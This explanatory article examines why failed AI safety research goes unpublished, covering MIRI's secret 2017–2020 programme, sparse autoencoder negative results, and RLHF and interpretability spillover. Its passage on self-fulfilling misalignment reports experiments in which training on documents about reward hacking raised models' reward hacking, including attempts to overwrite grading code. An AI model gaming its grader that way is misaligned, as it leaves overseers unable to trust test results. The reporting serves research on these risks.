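# Secrecy and the missing record of failed AI safety research

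## Failed research, secrecy and the terms used here

AI safety research often fails, and some failures are documented publicly in far more detail than others. In December 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced in a few paragraphs of its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", but it kept the work private. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for looking inside language models, did no better than much simpler tools. They released their code and listed all 113 datasets they used.

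Secrecy is an obvious possible explanation for the gaps in the record of failed AI safety research. MIRI adopted a policy in 2018 of keeping most results internal, and several AI companies restrict what their staff may publish. But researchers with nothing to hide also leave failures unpublished, because writing them up takes time and brings little reward. So nobody can tell from the gaps alone how many of them secrecy caused. Finding out requires comparing cases and using terms fairly carefully.

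### What counts as failure

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems behave as people intend, and on detecting when they do not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the aim as AI that is "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Dawn Song, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others drafted it for a conference of more than 100 participants. The field includes methods for assessing how dangerous a system is, building systems that meet a specification, and monitoring a system and intervening after its release. It does not include research on AI policy.

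At the smallest scale, a project fails when an experiment refutes a hypothesis, as happened when Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list using a much larger set of components, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that each component matches a concept a person would recognise. The researchers expected this to help with probing, which means training a simple classifier to tell from the numbers whether a text has some property, such as being a front-page headline. They expected probing to improve when data were scarce, lopsided or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts, but it did not.

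A method that works can also count as a failure if a simpler one works as well. In the same study, logistic regression, a textbook statistical technique, was applied to the model's raw numbers and beat the autoencoder probes on average in every one of those conditions. The term "negative result" covers both this kind of failure and a method that did not do what its inventors hoped.

At the largest scale, researchers give up a whole agenda, as MIRI's leaders did in 2020. They judge that the odds of success no longer justify the effort. Because this kind of failure rests on a judgement rather than a single experiment, it is easy to leave unrecorded and hard for an outsider to check.

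Some failed safety research looks successful. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns about safety benchmarks whose scores rise with a model's general capabilities. A developer can show progress on such a benchmark by training a more capable model, even if the safety method being tested contributed nothing. Nobody reports that failure because the method appears to have worked.

### What a failure report contains, and who needs one

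A failure report is a public account of a research project that did not work, covering what the researchers tried, what happened and, where they know it, why. The autoencoder paper by Kantamneni and colleagues is a thorough example. They stated their hypothesis and their reason for believing it, and they tuned each of the five standard probing methods they compared against. Anyone who trains many autoencoder probes and keeps the ones with the best test scores will find some that win by luck. To avoid this, the researchers tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the five standard methods improved results when the method was chosen on validation data before looking at the test score. With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure picked an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall performance fell slightly.

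They then repeated the core results on a second language model and looked for causes. On two of the three tasks where autoencoder probes had performed poorly on unfamiliar text, removing components that looked irrelevant improved the score slightly, which suggests that spurious correlations were part of the problem. They caution that the tool may still prove useful for something else.

A report like this can also correct an earlier, more positive one. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes its results as "substantially more negative" than those in a post the same researchers had published a few months before. Without the follow-up, the public record would have kept the more positive version.

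Records of failed research are most immediately useful to researchers choosing what to work on. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task, too few to tell whether the method was close to being useful or whether the field should try something else. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar negative result in parallel and cut back their work on the method. They said their own results alone would not have justified the change, and that negative results from other groups contributed to the decision.

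Research success is difficult to predict, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes, so funders rely on a group's track record. They need failure reports because a track record that omits failures is misleading. In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), MIRI acknowledged that one drawback of its new policy was that prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.

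New entrants are at an even greater disadvantage, because some results spread by word of mouth between neighbouring companies and newcomers are outside those conversations. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, describes how outsiders may therefore repeat work a company has already done in private, or avoid an obvious direction because they wrongly assume some company has covered it.

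### Four levels of disclosure

"Published" and "secret" are too coarse for comparing cases. The scale below is this reference's own and has no standing in the field. It asks which of four things an outsider can learn:

1. that the project existed;
2. that it failed;
3. why it failed;
4. the evidence, such as data, code, proofs or experimental logs, that would let someone else check the rest.

The autoencoder paper reaches all four levels, though it only partly explains the causes. MIRI's 2020 announcement reaches the second level and part of the third. Nate Soares, then the executive director, listed poor execution, the difficulty of the domain and flaws in the underlying theory as possible causes, but said he did not know which was to blame. An organisation that discloses nothing at the third level may therefore be hiding the cause, or may never have found one. Disclosure at the fourth level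 can make up for this, since outsiders with the evidence may find an explanation that the original team missed.

Projects that never reach the first level leave nothing to count, so even a careful survey of known cases will make the field look more open than it is.

### Information hazards and capabilities spillover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for silence its name. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard, which people in AI safety often shorten to "infohazard", as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. But Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of the information may far outweigh the harm.

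He also distinguishes between forms of dangerous information. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics. For example, knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone will build one. An attention hazard can arise when someone points out which published facts matter. Reports of failure pose less of an idea hazard than reports of success because they do not demonstrate a working method. The attention hazard is harder to avoid, because even at the first level of disclosure, an organisation that names a project reveals what it thought was worth investigating.

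In most AI safety cases, the hazard is capabilities spillover, the use of a safety finding to make AI systems more powerful. MIRI explained the worry with two analogies. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in each step of a calculation, makes results more trustworthy without speeding up the computation. A safety insight of that sort is fine to share widely. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, and a similar safety insight might contribute to more powerful AI years later. MIRI saw no reliable way to tell in advance what an insight would lead to.

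*Safetywashing* describes incentives to present capability work as safety work, for instance to appeal to grantmakers. This is mislabelling rather than spillover, because the finding was about capabilities from the start.

### Four motives for silence

Fear of a hazard is one of four motives for keeping quiet about a failed project. Another is commercial advantage, since a company that reports a dead end saves its rivals from exploring it. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that companies may also hold on to safety work in general because customers pay for reliability and because private safety methods would give a company a head start if regulation tightened. A third motive is reputation. Failure is embarrassing, a company that publishes a safety problem without a solution draws attention to the problem, and one that publishes a method too expensive to use invites criticism for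 not using it.

The remaining motive is to avoid the effort of writing, and the best evidence on it comes from a field with little secrecy. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments run under one American grant programme, so the full set was known, including the unpublished ones. According to Stanford GSB's *Neil Malhotra* (2014), researchers never wrote up nearly 65 percent of the studies with null findings, against 12 percent of those with mixed findings and 4 percent of those with strong ones. Of 26 researchers who explained in detail why they had not written up a null finding, 15 had assumed that nobody else would find it interesting, and nine had moved on to other experiments. Two had gone on to publish papers supporting their original hypotheses with different evidence.

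Survey experiments are very different from AI safety research, so the rates may not apply there. But most of these null results went unreported without any organisation wanting to hide them, so a missing failure report is weak evidence of concealment on its own.

Outsiders have trouble telling the motives for secrecy apart, and the broad term "information hazard" makes this harder. Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards includes the risks of strengthening a competitor, losing intellectual property, and damaging a reputation by revealing embarrassing facts. An organisation could therefore correctly call almost any unwelcome disclosure an information hazard. In the comparisons that follow, "the hazard motive" refers only to concern about danger to the public.

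A company can also have several motives at once for withholding a single finding. Suppose it learns that a failed safety method makes models more capable. It may keep quiet to stop others from building a more dangerous system, or to keep the gain for itself, and outsiders can't tell which from the silence alone.

Asking the company may not help, because companies often keep their reasons for withholding research secret too. This need not be bad faith. Bostrom observes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, so an organisation that explained in detail why a result was dangerous would give part of it away. But an organisation with nothing dangerous to protect can just as easily refuse to explain. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which draws on conversations with current and former employees, expresses confidence that leading AI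 companies keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. Bostrom takes the hazards of sharing information seriously, but also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

Dates sometimes help show whether an organization adopted secrecy to hide a failure. MIRI announced its policy two years before it announced the failure, so it is very unlikely to have adopted the policy to hide that particular outcome, although the policy may still have concealed it.

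### The instruments of secrecy

Under nondisclosure by default, results stay internal unless someone decides to release them, the reverse of the usual presumption in research. When MIRI adopted the policy, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought it useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

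Publication review is the internal approval a researcher needs before publishing. A company can require it and still publish a great deal. How much the review holds back depends largely on who decides and on what grounds, which outsiders seldom learn.

An embargo is a fixed delay between finishing a paper and being allowed to release it. A negative result may seem too stale to be worth releasing after months of waiting.

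Contracts can restrict what people say after they leave an employer. A nondisclosure agreement forbids revealing the employer's confidential information, and Bostrom lists it with patents and physical security among the ordinary ways firms protect what they know. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the employer, even with public facts. Someone bound only by a nondisclosure agreement may say openly that a well-known project failed and blame its managers, as long as they reveal nothing confidential. The same remark could breach a non-disparagement agreement.

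## How real the hazard is: human feedback training and interpretability

In two well-known cases, critics say that safety research made AI more powerful. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The other is a finding from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The designers of several newer architectures cite that finding as an inspiration. MIRI worried that nobody can tell in advance where a safety insight will lead. People still disagree about these two cases, even with several years of hindsight.

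### From simulated backflips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Normally a programmer writes the rule that assigns the reward, but this is hard for a task like cleaning a table, and a system may satisfy a badly written rule without doing what anyone wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried learning the rule from people instead, citing concern about AI systems with the wrong objectives as a motive.

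Their method is a loop. The system acts, and the software picks pairs of short clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person marks the better clip in each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour so that its scores predict these choices. If two clips have total scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

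$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Two behaviours with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and one that leads by a point has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The system then trains to maximise the predicted score, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

The method needed little human time. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment, and no experiment took more than about five hours of their work. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons. The researchers openly discussed wider uses, writing that handling goals nobody can specify precisely would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

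Applying human feedback training to language models took longer. Paul Christiano, the paper's lead author, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he and Alec Radford built a language-model prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. His whole account of the failure is that one sentence, published more than five years later. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and colleagues later made the method usable in OpenAI's products.

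*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI's researchers made by fine-tuning GPT-3 with human preferences between model outputs as the reward. InstructGPT had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in this fine-tuning, but it followed explicit instructions more reliably. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model trained in a similar way, with a free chat window. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

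### How much did RLHF speed things up?

Christiano stands by the work, arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has implemented the basic solutions, and that more ambitious proposals use the same components. His "wild guess" is that his involvement in RLHF and early language-model training from 2017 to 2020 accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

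His main reason is that companies would have adopted RLHF, or something like it, once it mattered commercially. He thinks imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. He also thinks that holding RLHF back would have left people underestimating what models could do, and that the catch-up would later have been more abrupt.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the chat interface mattered more, and that the public had not noticed how good the underlying models had become.

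The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is between two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on outputs that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head results that suggested a real but modest difference. However, OpenAI may also have changed the training data, and average scores on ordinary tasks may not reflect how badly a chatbot behaves when users provoke it, which is what a company cares about most. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, while Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly.

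The gap between Habryka and Christiano narrowed when they gave numbers. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano estimated that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka favoured 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would put its share at four to eight weeks or more. These are guesses by two people with a stake in the argument, but the range is useful because even Habryka, the critic, put the effect of what may be the largest spillover in the field's history at a matter of months.

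Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF did no good if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has value even when it is inevitable. That seems right, but developing RLHF sooner also brings any harm from it sooner.

None of this shows that secrecy would have helped. OpenAI employed both the people who brought RLHF to language models and the people who built ChatGPT, so a rule against publishing would not have kept the method from its most important user. According to Habryka, no capabilities-focused lab other than Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, had set up its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. If he is right, five years of published papers led few rivals to copy the method, and the race began with ChatGPT's release.

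### Induction heads and new architectures

Most language models are transformers, which are built around attention, a mechanism that compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with the ones before it. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, if "Harry Potter" has already appeared in the text, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". In 2022, researchers at Anthropic argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

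Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but they used to be worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why, using tests taken from the induction-head research. In one, the model had to recall the token that had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. Attention scored 100 percent, while two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent. On a related task, recalling the value paired with a given key, the three scored 100, 86 and 78 percent respectively.

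The researchers inferred from these failures that the older models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across a sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both, and it scored 100 and 99.8 percent on the two tests. On ordinary web text, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 and 24.9 for the older models.

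Interpretability research did influence H3's design, though it is less clear how much. The designers learned what to test for from the induction-head research, but they borrowed a key part of the mechanism, multiplying signals together, from earlier work on a more efficient form of attention. The layer inspired by interpretability also had only a small advantage in hybrids that kept two ordinary attention layers. The H3 hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6, and a hybrid built on Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction test badly, reached 19.8.

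Other designers kept using the tests. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) built on H3 and described its design tasks as grounded in interpretability research. Its model matched transformer quality with 20 percent less training compute on texts of about 2,000 tokens. *Mamba* (2023) reports that a small model trained on induction sequences of 256 tokens could handle far longer ones, in tests of up to about a million tokens. *Geometric SSM* (2025) introduces a harder version of the same task. Tri Dao co-wrote the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers.

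Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that they knew of only two capabilities papers that had the induction-head work as a core motivation. In the comments on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about H3, Chan wrote that as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew.

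That reassurance is out of date. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Granite-4.0-H among released models that combine a few ordinary attention layers with many that need less computation. Granite uses Mamba-2, which descends directly from Mamba, so at least one line of designs runs from the induction-head tests to current products. Qwen3.5 uses a layer from a different line of research, and hybrids might well have been developed without interpretability. The evidence supports the view that interpretability contributed to hybrid models, but it doesn't show how much later they would have appeared without it.

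Interpretability researchers sometimes present the spillover as a benefit of their work. Zeng and colleagues found that removing the earliest of a model's less compute-intensive layers cut its accuracy at looking up facts in its prompt to 5 percent or less, and they note that such findings show designers which layers they can remove or rebuild. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, defends the field partly by arguing that studying attention has led to fundamental improvements in models.

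### Published accounts of AI misbehaviour

Published safety research could also cause harm without any person reading it. Developers train language models on internet text, which includes research on how AI systems misbehave, and a model might learn the behaviour from the description. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, named this "self-fulfilling misalignment". *On closed-door AI safety research* lists it among the legitimate reasons for withholding work, but expresses doubt that it outweighs the benefits of publishing.

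Hu, Wright and colleagues tested the idea at Anthropic and published preliminary results in January 2025 as *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task while violating its intent, for example by rewriting the test that grades your code. The researchers generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one describing a Claude that often hacks its rewards and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking. The researchers then continued training several models on one set or the other.

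In the largest model of the main series, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and the second lowered it to 3.5 percent. Scratchpad reasoning about how to get more reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 percent after the first set. The pattern was uneven, and one of the mid-sized models showed no increase in hacking. More extreme behaviour stayed rare. In a separate test with a smaller Claude model, Haiku, attempts to overwrite the grading code rose from 0.02 to 0.09 percent.

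Realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, brought those overwriting attempts back to zero or nearly zero. Some milder effects survived in weaker form. In another experiment, models trained on the pro-hacking documents looked normal after post-training, but sought reward more than other models once the researchers put them in an environment that encouraged hacking. So normal behavior after post-training doesn't prove that the influence is gone.

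The amount of text matters a great deal. The pro-hacking set held 149.9 million tokens, and most of the change came within the first 59 million or so. At about three-quarters of a word per token, those 59 million tokens equal roughly 9,000 reports of 5,000 words each, all supporting the same claim, which is more than any research group writes about one kind of failure.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to how developers build models by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with an aligned and a misaligned option and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. The middle column below covers topics that also appeared in the researchers' synthetic documents, and the last covers topics that did not.

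| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered topics | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI seems to make a model behave worse before post-training, but adding more bad examples did little further damage, and none outside the topics they covered. After post-training, the model with extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. This is only partly reassuring, because Tice and colleagues also found ways of adding such text that caused lasting harm.

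There is some evidence of the effect beyond experiments designed to produce it. Anthropic researchers, quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), saw signs in some evaluations that earlier alignment papers in the training data had influenced a model's behaviour.

Even so, developers can deal with most of this hazard. They can filter their training data or add accounts of AI behaving well. Adding these accounts was more effective in these results, and it lowered average scores on standard capability tests by at most four percentage points. Authors have more reason for care when they describe a new way for a model to evade detection, or when they publish test questions that will stop working once models have seen them. A report that sparse autoencoders performed worse than logistic regression includes no such method or questions.

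### What a failure gives away

RLHF and the discovery of induction heads were both successes. A failed project reveals less, but it can still help a capabilities team in two ways.

A report that a safety method failed can help a capabilities team by ruling out an idea, but only if the team would have tried it. Most safety methods aim at something capabilities teams are not pursuing, such as detecting deception, so learning that one failed saves them no work.

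A failure report can also contain useful by-products, as H3 shows. Its designers started from a negative result, the failure of older state space models on two simple tests. Knowing only that those models had failed would have helped them little, but the diagnosis of what the models lacked was close to a specification for the next one. On the four-level scale of disclosure, most of the spillover risk in a failure report therefore lies at the third level, why the project failed, and the fourth, the evidence, which are also the levels other safety researchers need most. But H3 grew out of a failed attempt to build better language models. Diagnosing why a safety method failed is less likely to reveal how to make a model stronger.

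Some safety methods fail only because they are tried too early, on models that are too small. Christiano had hoped that debate (in which AI systems argue and a human judges between them) and related methods would start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He now thinks he underestimated the necessary scale by a factor of about 100. A report on such a failure should give the size of the model. Otherwise, readers may abandon a safety method that would work a few years later, and capabilities teams may be the only ones who try it again.

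### Publishing almost nothing, or almost everything

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, has made the strongest case for silence. Leake argues that researchers must learn to build a safe superintelligence before anyone builds an unsafe one, so a publication should be judged by whether it helps safety more than it helps capabilities. Far more people work on capabilities, with far more money, and they can use almost any insight into how AI works. Safety is also the harder problem, and more of its work has to be done in sequence. Leake thinks even a design for a safe system is only a few changes away from an unsafe one.

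Leake concludes that researchers should share ideas about AI only in private with trusted colleagues, or keep them to themselves. Leake argues that this holds even if the effect of sharing is small, because a small push in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction, and even if an idea is already public, because discussing it draws more attention to it. Leake accepts that this would slow safety research but thinks the alternative is worse.

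The weak point is the step from "more people work on capabilities" to "publishing helps capabilities more". A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post drew the opposite conclusion from the same head count, arguing that so few people work on interpretability that each published result adds proportionally more to it than to capabilities. Who is right depends on how useful the particular finding is to each side. Leake may well be right about a general theory of how neural networks learn. But news that a method of detecting deception failed is of little use to capabilities teams and very useful to the few safety researchers considering the same method.

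Another commenter on the post argued that safety and capabilities belong to "one tech tree". On this view, a tool that helps researchers understand a network well enough to align it will also help them improve it, and current tools are harmless only because they don't work very well. This is a serious worry about future successes, but it also implies that a tool that failed because it explained too little is fairly safe to write about.

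Hobbhahn and Chan reject any general rule and recommend weighing each finding's value for safety against its value for capabilities. In practice this favours publishing most interpretability work, because publication lets more people build on a result, helps newcomers outside private circles, and exposes the work to criticism. They would send a foundational insight to a small trusted group first. They see less danger in detection techniques such as probing, and very little in further evidence for something already known. By that standard, most failed interpretability projects should be published.

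They also warn that five harmless publications are poor evidence that a major one will be harmless, because a few findings probably account for most of the impact, good or bad. The researchers they consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, wanted a large, open field and thought newcomers worried far too much about hazards. Nate Soares of MIRI would have preferred a large community that shared results freely among its members but not with outsiders.

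Another argument for openness is that software tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things. A secret tool gets little of this, and its failures take longer to find.

### An illustrative calculation

The following invented numbers illustrate where the disagreement lies. Suppose a safety project has failed and ten other groups each have a 30 percent chance of trying the same idea. Without a report, three of them will try it on average. If a report would dissuade half of those, and each attempt takes six researcher-months, the report prevents 1.5 attempts and saves nine researcher-months. Writing it takes one, so the net gain is eight.

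Let $p$ be the probability that the report causes a capabilities spillover, and $H$ the harm if it does, measured in researcher-months of safety work lost. Publishing pays if

$$p \times H < 8$$

To estimate $H$, suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety and that each loses a day of preparation when AI is sped up by a day. One day of acceleration then removes about 33 researcher-months of preparation.

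| Assumed harm of a spillover | $H$ in researcher-months | Publishing pays if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of acceleration, in line with Christiano's guess about his own work | 100 | 8% |
| Twelve weeks, the middle of Habryka's range for ChatGPT | 2,800 | 0.3% |
| The loss of ten years of the whole field's work | 120,000 | 0.007% |

The benefit is the same in every row, so the answer depends on the assumed harm. Someone who thinks a typical failure report has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a spillover should publish in the first two rows and stay silent in the third.

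For most failed projects, a one in 1,000 chance of a spillover on the scale of ChatGPT looks too high. Critics have one plausible example of that size, and it came from a method that worked. The last row is harder to dismiss, because nobody can measure a probability of one in 15,000, and a sufficiently worried person can always assume a harm large enough to justify silence. But assuming higher stakes for AI in general isn't enough to justify silence, because it also makes the nine months of saved safety research more valuable. There must also be a reason to think that this particular report could cancel thousands of times more safety work than it saves.

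A private report is sometimes a good compromise. If the author knows who the ten groups are, sending it only to them saves the same nine months with less risk of spillover, but it doesn't help groups the author doesn't know about.

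## MIRI's undisclosed research programme, 2017 to 2020

MIRI's 2017 programme is the best-known AI safety project to have failed in secret. MIRI told the public what it hoped to achieve and explained at length why it would not publish the results. No technical account of the programme seems to have appeared by late 2026.

### What MIRI told the public

MIRI had been known for its work in mathematics. Its most admired result, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The new programme relied much more on software. Nate Soares described it in November 2018, in the post that explained the secrecy policy.

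The programme's most ambitious aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that did not depend on gradient descent, the method developers use to train nearly all modern AI systems. In this method, a program measures a system's error, slightly adjusts each of the system's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Because nobody designs the resulting system, it is hard to tell how it works. Soares worried that a powerful system trained this way might pursue something other than what its developers had trained it for. He compared such training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control.

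MIRI wanted a method as broadly applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start to be transparent and easy to aim at a chosen goal. The method did not need to be fast or efficient, and Soares wrote that it would not be used for tasks such as sorting cat pictures anytime soon. MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that a person could follow as thinking, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. It was experimenting with alignment problems that Soares called "deeper" than any previously tried in software, though he did not name them.

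The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks that the parts of a program fit together before the program runs. MIRI (2019) reported that Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer, had moved to Berkeley to work more closely with the team. One attraction of this style of work was the clear feedback on whether code passed the compiler's checks.

It was much less clear whether the research as a whole was succeeding. MIRI's goal was what Soares called "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians in 1700 but need not confuse a student today, because Georg Cantor and others worked out the concepts. Soares admitted that anyone judging MIRI's progress would have to rely mostly on abstract arguments, with little support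 from working demonstrations. He was still optimistic, writing that nobody involved expected the research to die soon and that some hoped it would open a way to attack every basic alignment problem.

Outsiders could learn little from a description this general, but some tried to assess it. In the comments on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, a forum post that linked to the announcement, Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. He argued that any model that can recognise cats will be complicated, whatever it is made of, and that the best hope might be to break the complexity into pieces small enough for a person to understand. If Steiner was right, the programme had a serious problem from the beginning. MIRI's researchers may have had a good answer to it, or they may have found over three years of work that they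 had none.

### Five reasons for secrecy

Under its new policy of nondisclosure by default, MIRI usually meant to release a result only if someone expected a specific benefit to safety. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers free online before peer review. Axios called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous research. Soares gave five reasons for the policy.

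| Reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction and similar disasters | Speed |
| Half-formed ideas would be of little use to a wider audience | The effort of explaining |
| Researchers would progress faster if they did not have to write for outsiders or justify their intuitions to them | Focus, and freedom from scrutiny |
| Insights might help others build more powerful AI, and researchers think more freely when they need not worry about that | Hazard, and its effect on researchers |
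| Even when such a worry turns out to be silly, it is better to check it before publishing than before telling colleagues | Speed, and the handling of hazards |

Only the last two reasons assume that the research could be dangerous, and both are partly about productivity. MIRI would still have had three reasons to publish less even if someone had proved that its research could never make AI more powerful.

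The argument about hazard rests on the two analogies described earlier, interval arithmetic and probability theory. In interval arithmetic, the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1 is a number between 1.97 and 2.03, so the user learns how large the error could be. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights were like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that the people building powerful AI would adopt them.

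If a theory of safe optimisation turned out to be like probability theory, publishing it might do harm many years later. Nobody could tell in advance whether it would turn out that way, so Soares concluded that MIRI should wait, possibly for a very long time, before releasing anything.

Soares thought the danger would matter less if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was close. An abstract theory would then have no time to change how companies build AI, and would be useful mainly for any help it gave with their existing systems. But people at MIRI disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it was near.

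MIRI's more unusual argument was that secrecy helped researchers think freely. Soares reported that he and other researchers flinched from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. MIRI had gone to great lengths to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although it involved no practical engineering, and researchers who expect to do that for every idea may avoid thinking of new ones. They said that they could think more freely, and that their discussions ranged further, at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. David Manheim, commenting on Bensinger's post, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where discussing how to prevent an attack can give an attacker ideas.

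This is plausible, but the only evidence is researchers' impressions of their own work, and a closed retreat differs from an ordinary week in more ways than secrecy. During the pandemic in 2020, many of MIRI's staff lived and worked together in the countryside. MIRI reported that research felt faster there too, although its secrecy policy had not changed. Quiet and good company may therefore explain much of what the researchers noticed on the retreats.

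### The costs MIRI expected

Soares acknowledged that he expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback from people elsewhere, and raise money from donors who could see less of its work. MIRI would also do less to speed up other people's work, and keeping secrets would bring social and administrative burdens. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and they were the reason MIRI had not adopted the policy years before. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI held a finding back, the more likely somebody else was to waste time rediscovering it.

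He did not mention what would happen to the record if the programme failed. The omission matters because the policy kept a result private unless somebody made a case for releasing it. A promising result has supporters who can explain what good its release would do. When a project fails, its researchers move on, and a report would benefit strangers who may never know that it saved them a year. A rule that MIRI designed to keep dangerous successes private will therefore tend to keep harmless failures private too, without anybody deciding to hide them.

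Researchers could still publish a project's results if everyone on it thought they should obviously be public, and MIRI kept publishing other research throughout the period. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and others released an influential paper on AI systems that develop goals of their own during training. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents. But MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research, so outsiders could not use it to judge how the private work was going.

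Commenters on Bensinger's post raised two problems that the secrecy created for other researchers. Donald Hobson pointed out that future researchers often prepare by reading a group's existing work, sometimes for years, and suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited ambitions, said it would be frustrating to duplicate what MIRI had already worked out. He was thinking of successes, but a doctoral student can just as easily duplicate a failure, and would have less to show for it.

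### From "steady progress" to failure

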